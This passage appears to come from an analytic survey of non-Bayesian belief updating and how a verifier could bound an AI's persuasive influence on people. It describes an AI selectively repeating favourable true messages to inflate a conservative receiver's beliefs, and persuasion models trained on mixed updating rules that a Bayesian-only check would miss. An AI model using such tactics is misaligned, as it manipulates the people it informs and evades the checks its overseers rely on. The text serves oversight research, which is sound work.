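Bayes' rule sets the weight on the prior (α) and the weight on the message (β) to 1. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe people with α below 1 as neglecting their prior, those with β below 1 as underreacting to messages, and those with β above 1 as overreacting.

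If α is 0.5, a message with no evidence still replaces the person's odds with their square root. The largest shift this causes is 0.15, from a prior of about 0.11 to a posterior of about 0.26. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 moves to about 1 in 100, which multiplies the odds by 100. This factor grows as the prior gets lower, so no limit on it holds for every prior, however uninformative the messages are. If α is 1, which *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls geometric distortion, the odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio to the power β, whatever the prior. The bound then holds for every prior, with *L*^β in place of *L*.

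| α | β | Largest shift, no evidence | Largest shift, *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Neglecting the prior can also protect people in a long conversation, because each new message weakens the effect of earlier ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, if every message has a likelihood ratio of at most *L*, someone whose odds start at or below *L*² can never pass *L*². When *L* is 1.5, their probability never exceeds about 69 percent, however many messages they receive, whereas twenty such messages can take a Bayesian from 2 percent to 98 percent.

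At the extreme, α is 0, and a message without evidence resets the person's belief to 0.5. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an experiment in which some beliefs reset this way after uninformative signals. The researchers then fitted updating rules to each participant to learn whether resets were occasional slips or a stable habit of some people.

Azrieli and Das examine conservative receivers, who move only part of the way from their prior to the Bayesian posterior. A single message shifts them less than it shifts a Bayesian, so the usual bound still holds, but selectively repeating messages can raise their average belief. Suppose a receiver starts at 0.3, always moves halfway, and hears the truth about a proposition that is true 30 percent of the time. Good news moves them to 0.65 and bad news to 0.15, which still averages 0.3. If the AI repeats good news once but never repeats bad news,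 the good-news posterior becomes 0.825 and the average rises to 0.35. With endless repetition of good news, the average approaches 0.405. The AI has said nothing false, and a Bayesian would have ignored the repeats.

Azrieli and Das prove that a sender gains from this kind of sequence in several standard persuasion problems, although the gain is limited, unlike the gain from correlation neglect. A verifier can still bound a conservative receiver's odds by multiplying the ratio limits of the individual messages. But a tighter bound that relies on favourable and unfavourable messages cancelling may fail, because they don't cancel exactly for these receivers.

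### No single worst rule

De Clippel and Zhang (2022) built the general theory that this work extends. It covers any receiver whose posterior depends only on their prior and on the posterior that Bayes' rule would give. A sender who knows such a receiver's updating rule can find the best policy by much the same method as for a Bayesian.

They also proved that when two different rules of this kind are invertible, meaning that different Bayesian posteriors always lead to different beliefs, neither is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. For instance, a prosecutor who wants convictions does worse with a conservative judge than with a Bayesian one. But suppose he wants guilty defendants to get light sentences, and the judge gives a heavy one whenever she is more than 80 percent sure of guilt. If he reveals that a defendant is guilty, a Bayesian judge becomes certain and gives a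 heavy sentence. A conservative judge who starts at 30 percent and moves only halfway to certainty stops at 65 percent and gives a light one.

Cheng and colleagues restate the theorem and conclude that an AI optimised for one assumed updating rule is not guaranteed to do best with people who follow other rules. A verifier therefore cannot cover every rule by checking only the one that looks most dangerous in one setting. This also applies to posterior ceilings, because which rule gives the higher posterior depends on the prior. After a message with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, someone who started at 0.1 ends at 0.14 under Bayes' rule and 0.33 with α = 0.5, while someone who started at 0.9 ends at 0.93 under Bayes' rule and 0.82 with α = 0.5.

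Feng, Ho and Tang (2024), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study quantal response, in which receivers are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. They find conditions under which the form of policy that is best for a fully rational receiver remains best, exactly or approximately. They also study policies for a sender who doesn't know how rational the receiver is. Bounds on belief still hold under quantal response, but they support weaker conclusions about actions. Suppose the odds that a judge convicts are *e* raised to five times her expected gain from convicting rather than acquitting. If she gives guilt a probability of 0.45, and a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that gain is −0.1. She still convicts 38 percent of the time, so keeping her probability of guilt below 0.5 doesn't prevent convictions.

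In *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, Massicot and Langbort (2022) assume only that the receiver behaves almost like a Bayesian, without choosing a particular model. The further the receiver may depart from Bayes' rule, the less information the sender shares, which leaves the receiver worse off. A verifier could similarly assume, for example, that every posterior lies within 0.05 of the Bayesian one. With *L* = 4, the largest shift from one message would then rise from 0.33 to 0.38. But if the error can recur with each message, twenty messages that carry no evidence could move someone's belief from near 0 to near 1.

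### Replacing a set of priors with a set of rules

Formally, a set of updating rules can represent any set of priors. Alonso and Câmara convert one person's posterior into another's by multiplying the odds by a constant, so a verifier could fix one base prior and treat every other prior as a distortion of the base prior's posterior. The set of rules could then also cover people who overreact, neglect their priors or trust the AI too much.

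The ceiling is easy to calculate for Grether's rule. Suppose no prior exceeds 0.3, no likelihood ratio exceeds 4, α lies between 0.5 and 1, and β lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The posterior is highest when the prior, the likelihood ratio and β are at their maximums and α is at its minimum. A smaller α raises the posterior here because the prior is below one half. The posterior odds are then √(3/7) × 4^1.5 ≈ 5.2, so the verifier can certify a ceiling of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for Bayesians.

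A set with no restrictions is useless, because one conceivable rule is to be certain of whatever the AI said last. The verifier therefore has to rule out some ways of updating, and needs evidence to do it. Surveys of priors can't supply this evidence, but controlled experiments can. Taking logarithms of Grether's rule gives

ln(posterior odds) = α × ln(prior odds) + β × ln(likelihood ratio)

Researchers can estimate the two weights for each person by varying both the prior and a ratio that participants know. Messages that participants know to be uninformative are especially useful, because any movement after them comes from α alone. With ordinary chatbot replies, researchers see only the product of β and the logarithm of the perceived ratio, so they can't distinguish someone who overreacts from someone who overestimates the AI's accuracy. Telling people the AI's true accuracy might help only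 those who overestimate it.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a way to distinguish some of these explanations. It identifies a condition on behaviour, called Homogeneity, that expresses complete trust in the stated signalling policy. Several models of non-Bayesian updating satisfy this condition, while a Bayesian who is unsure how the messages are generated can violate it. A violation would therefore suggest that the verifier should widen the set of perceived ratios before dropping the assumption that the receiver follows Bayes' rule.

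Existing experiments with AI don't narrow the set much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people recommendations from an AI without explaining how it produced them. Two non-Bayesian rules fit the average response better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. In one, people find the belief nearest to their prior that satisfies a constraint set by the new information, then move only part of the way to it. People also stopped updating altogether at thresholds that differed between participants.

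*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) fitted competing rules to 656 records of how people's beliefs changed as they worked with an AI. The rule that most often fit best was no change at all, followed by one that responds differently to the AI's successes and failures. Other rules fit smaller groups best, such as one in which people change their beliefs only after strong enough evidence. The researchers also tested whether their method could identify the rules behind artificial data, and the results made them more cautious about saying which rule produced each record. A verifier could use such data to argue for including several rules, but not yet for excluding many.

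Cheng and colleagues tested what a sender gains from allowing for receivers with different updating rules. They trained small language models to argue criminal cases before simulated courts, using trial records from London's Old Bailey. Models trained against courts with a mixture of updating rules changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian courts, and the advantage remained when they had to persuade GPT-5-mini, a separate language model. A verifier who tests an AI only on simulated Bayesian receivers could therefore miss persuasive strategies that work on others.
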